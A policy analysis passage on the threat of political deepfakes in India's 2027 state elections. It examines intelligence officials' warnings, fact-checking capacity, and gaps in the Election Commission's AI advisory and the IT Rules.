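On 21 October 2026 unnamed intelligence officials warned of a surge in political deepfakes, particularly in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Manipur. One told the news agency IANS that hostile groups inside and outside the country would exploit tension over the revision of the electoral rolls (Nanjappa, 2026, *Deepfake threat looms over 2027 assembly polls; agencies flag UP, Punjab, Manipur*). Another predicted that these groups would increase their output from 5–10 fake videos a day to at least 100–150, hoping to overwhelm fact-checkers. A third said they were targeting rural areas,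 according to The Sentinel's *Deepfake Scare* (2026), which carried the same story.

The officials gave no public evidence for these numbers, and a security agency has an interest in stressing foreign and "anti-national" threats. The number of videos is also a poor guide to their influence, since one Instagram account drew most of the recorded views in the Assam study. But the concern about capacity is reasonable, because BOOM published 219 fact-checks involving AI in all of 2025, and at the predicted rate that many new fakes would appear in about two days.

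Labels would do almost nothing about this threat, because an anonymous group trying to deceive voters won't label its videos. Officials would need to find the most widely shared fakes quickly and send platforms valid notices. In October, Punjab's High Court enforced the minimum police rank for issuing such notices. The warnings also omit the parties, whose own unlabelled videos are the only ones the Commission's advisory clearly covers.

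The Commission has begun preparing for the early elections in other ways. On 10 November it told the five states that retired officials re-employed by state governments must stay politically neutral while the Model Code is in force, according to IANS's *ECI tightens political neutrality rules for retired officials* (2026). Hindustan Times' *ECI extends neutrality restrictions re-employed officials in poll-bound states* (2026) reported that the Commission based this on 1984 and 1991 instructions to government employees. It could close gaps in the AI advisory in the same way, for instance by stating when a party is considered to have received notice of a fake, or by stating that a video label must stay on screen throughout.

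If the Election Commission does not issue a binding rule and the government makes no further changes to the IT Rules, parties and platforms will work under the rules of spring 2026 for the 2027 polls: the October 2025 advisory, the amended IT Rules, the Model Code, advance approval of paid advertisements and section 126.

Two developments could still change the platforms' duties before the early polls. The government may finalise its April proposal to keep labels on screen throughout a video, and on 18 January the Delhi High Court is due to resume hearing a challenge to automated removals.

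In early December 2026 the Commission had not yet announced the schedule for the first five states, so the Model Code was not in force there. A party in Uttar Pradesh that posted a realistic AI video of a rival on Instagram would have to declare it to the platform, which would have to label it. The party would also need the Commission's larger label if the advisory applies between elections, which is unsettled.
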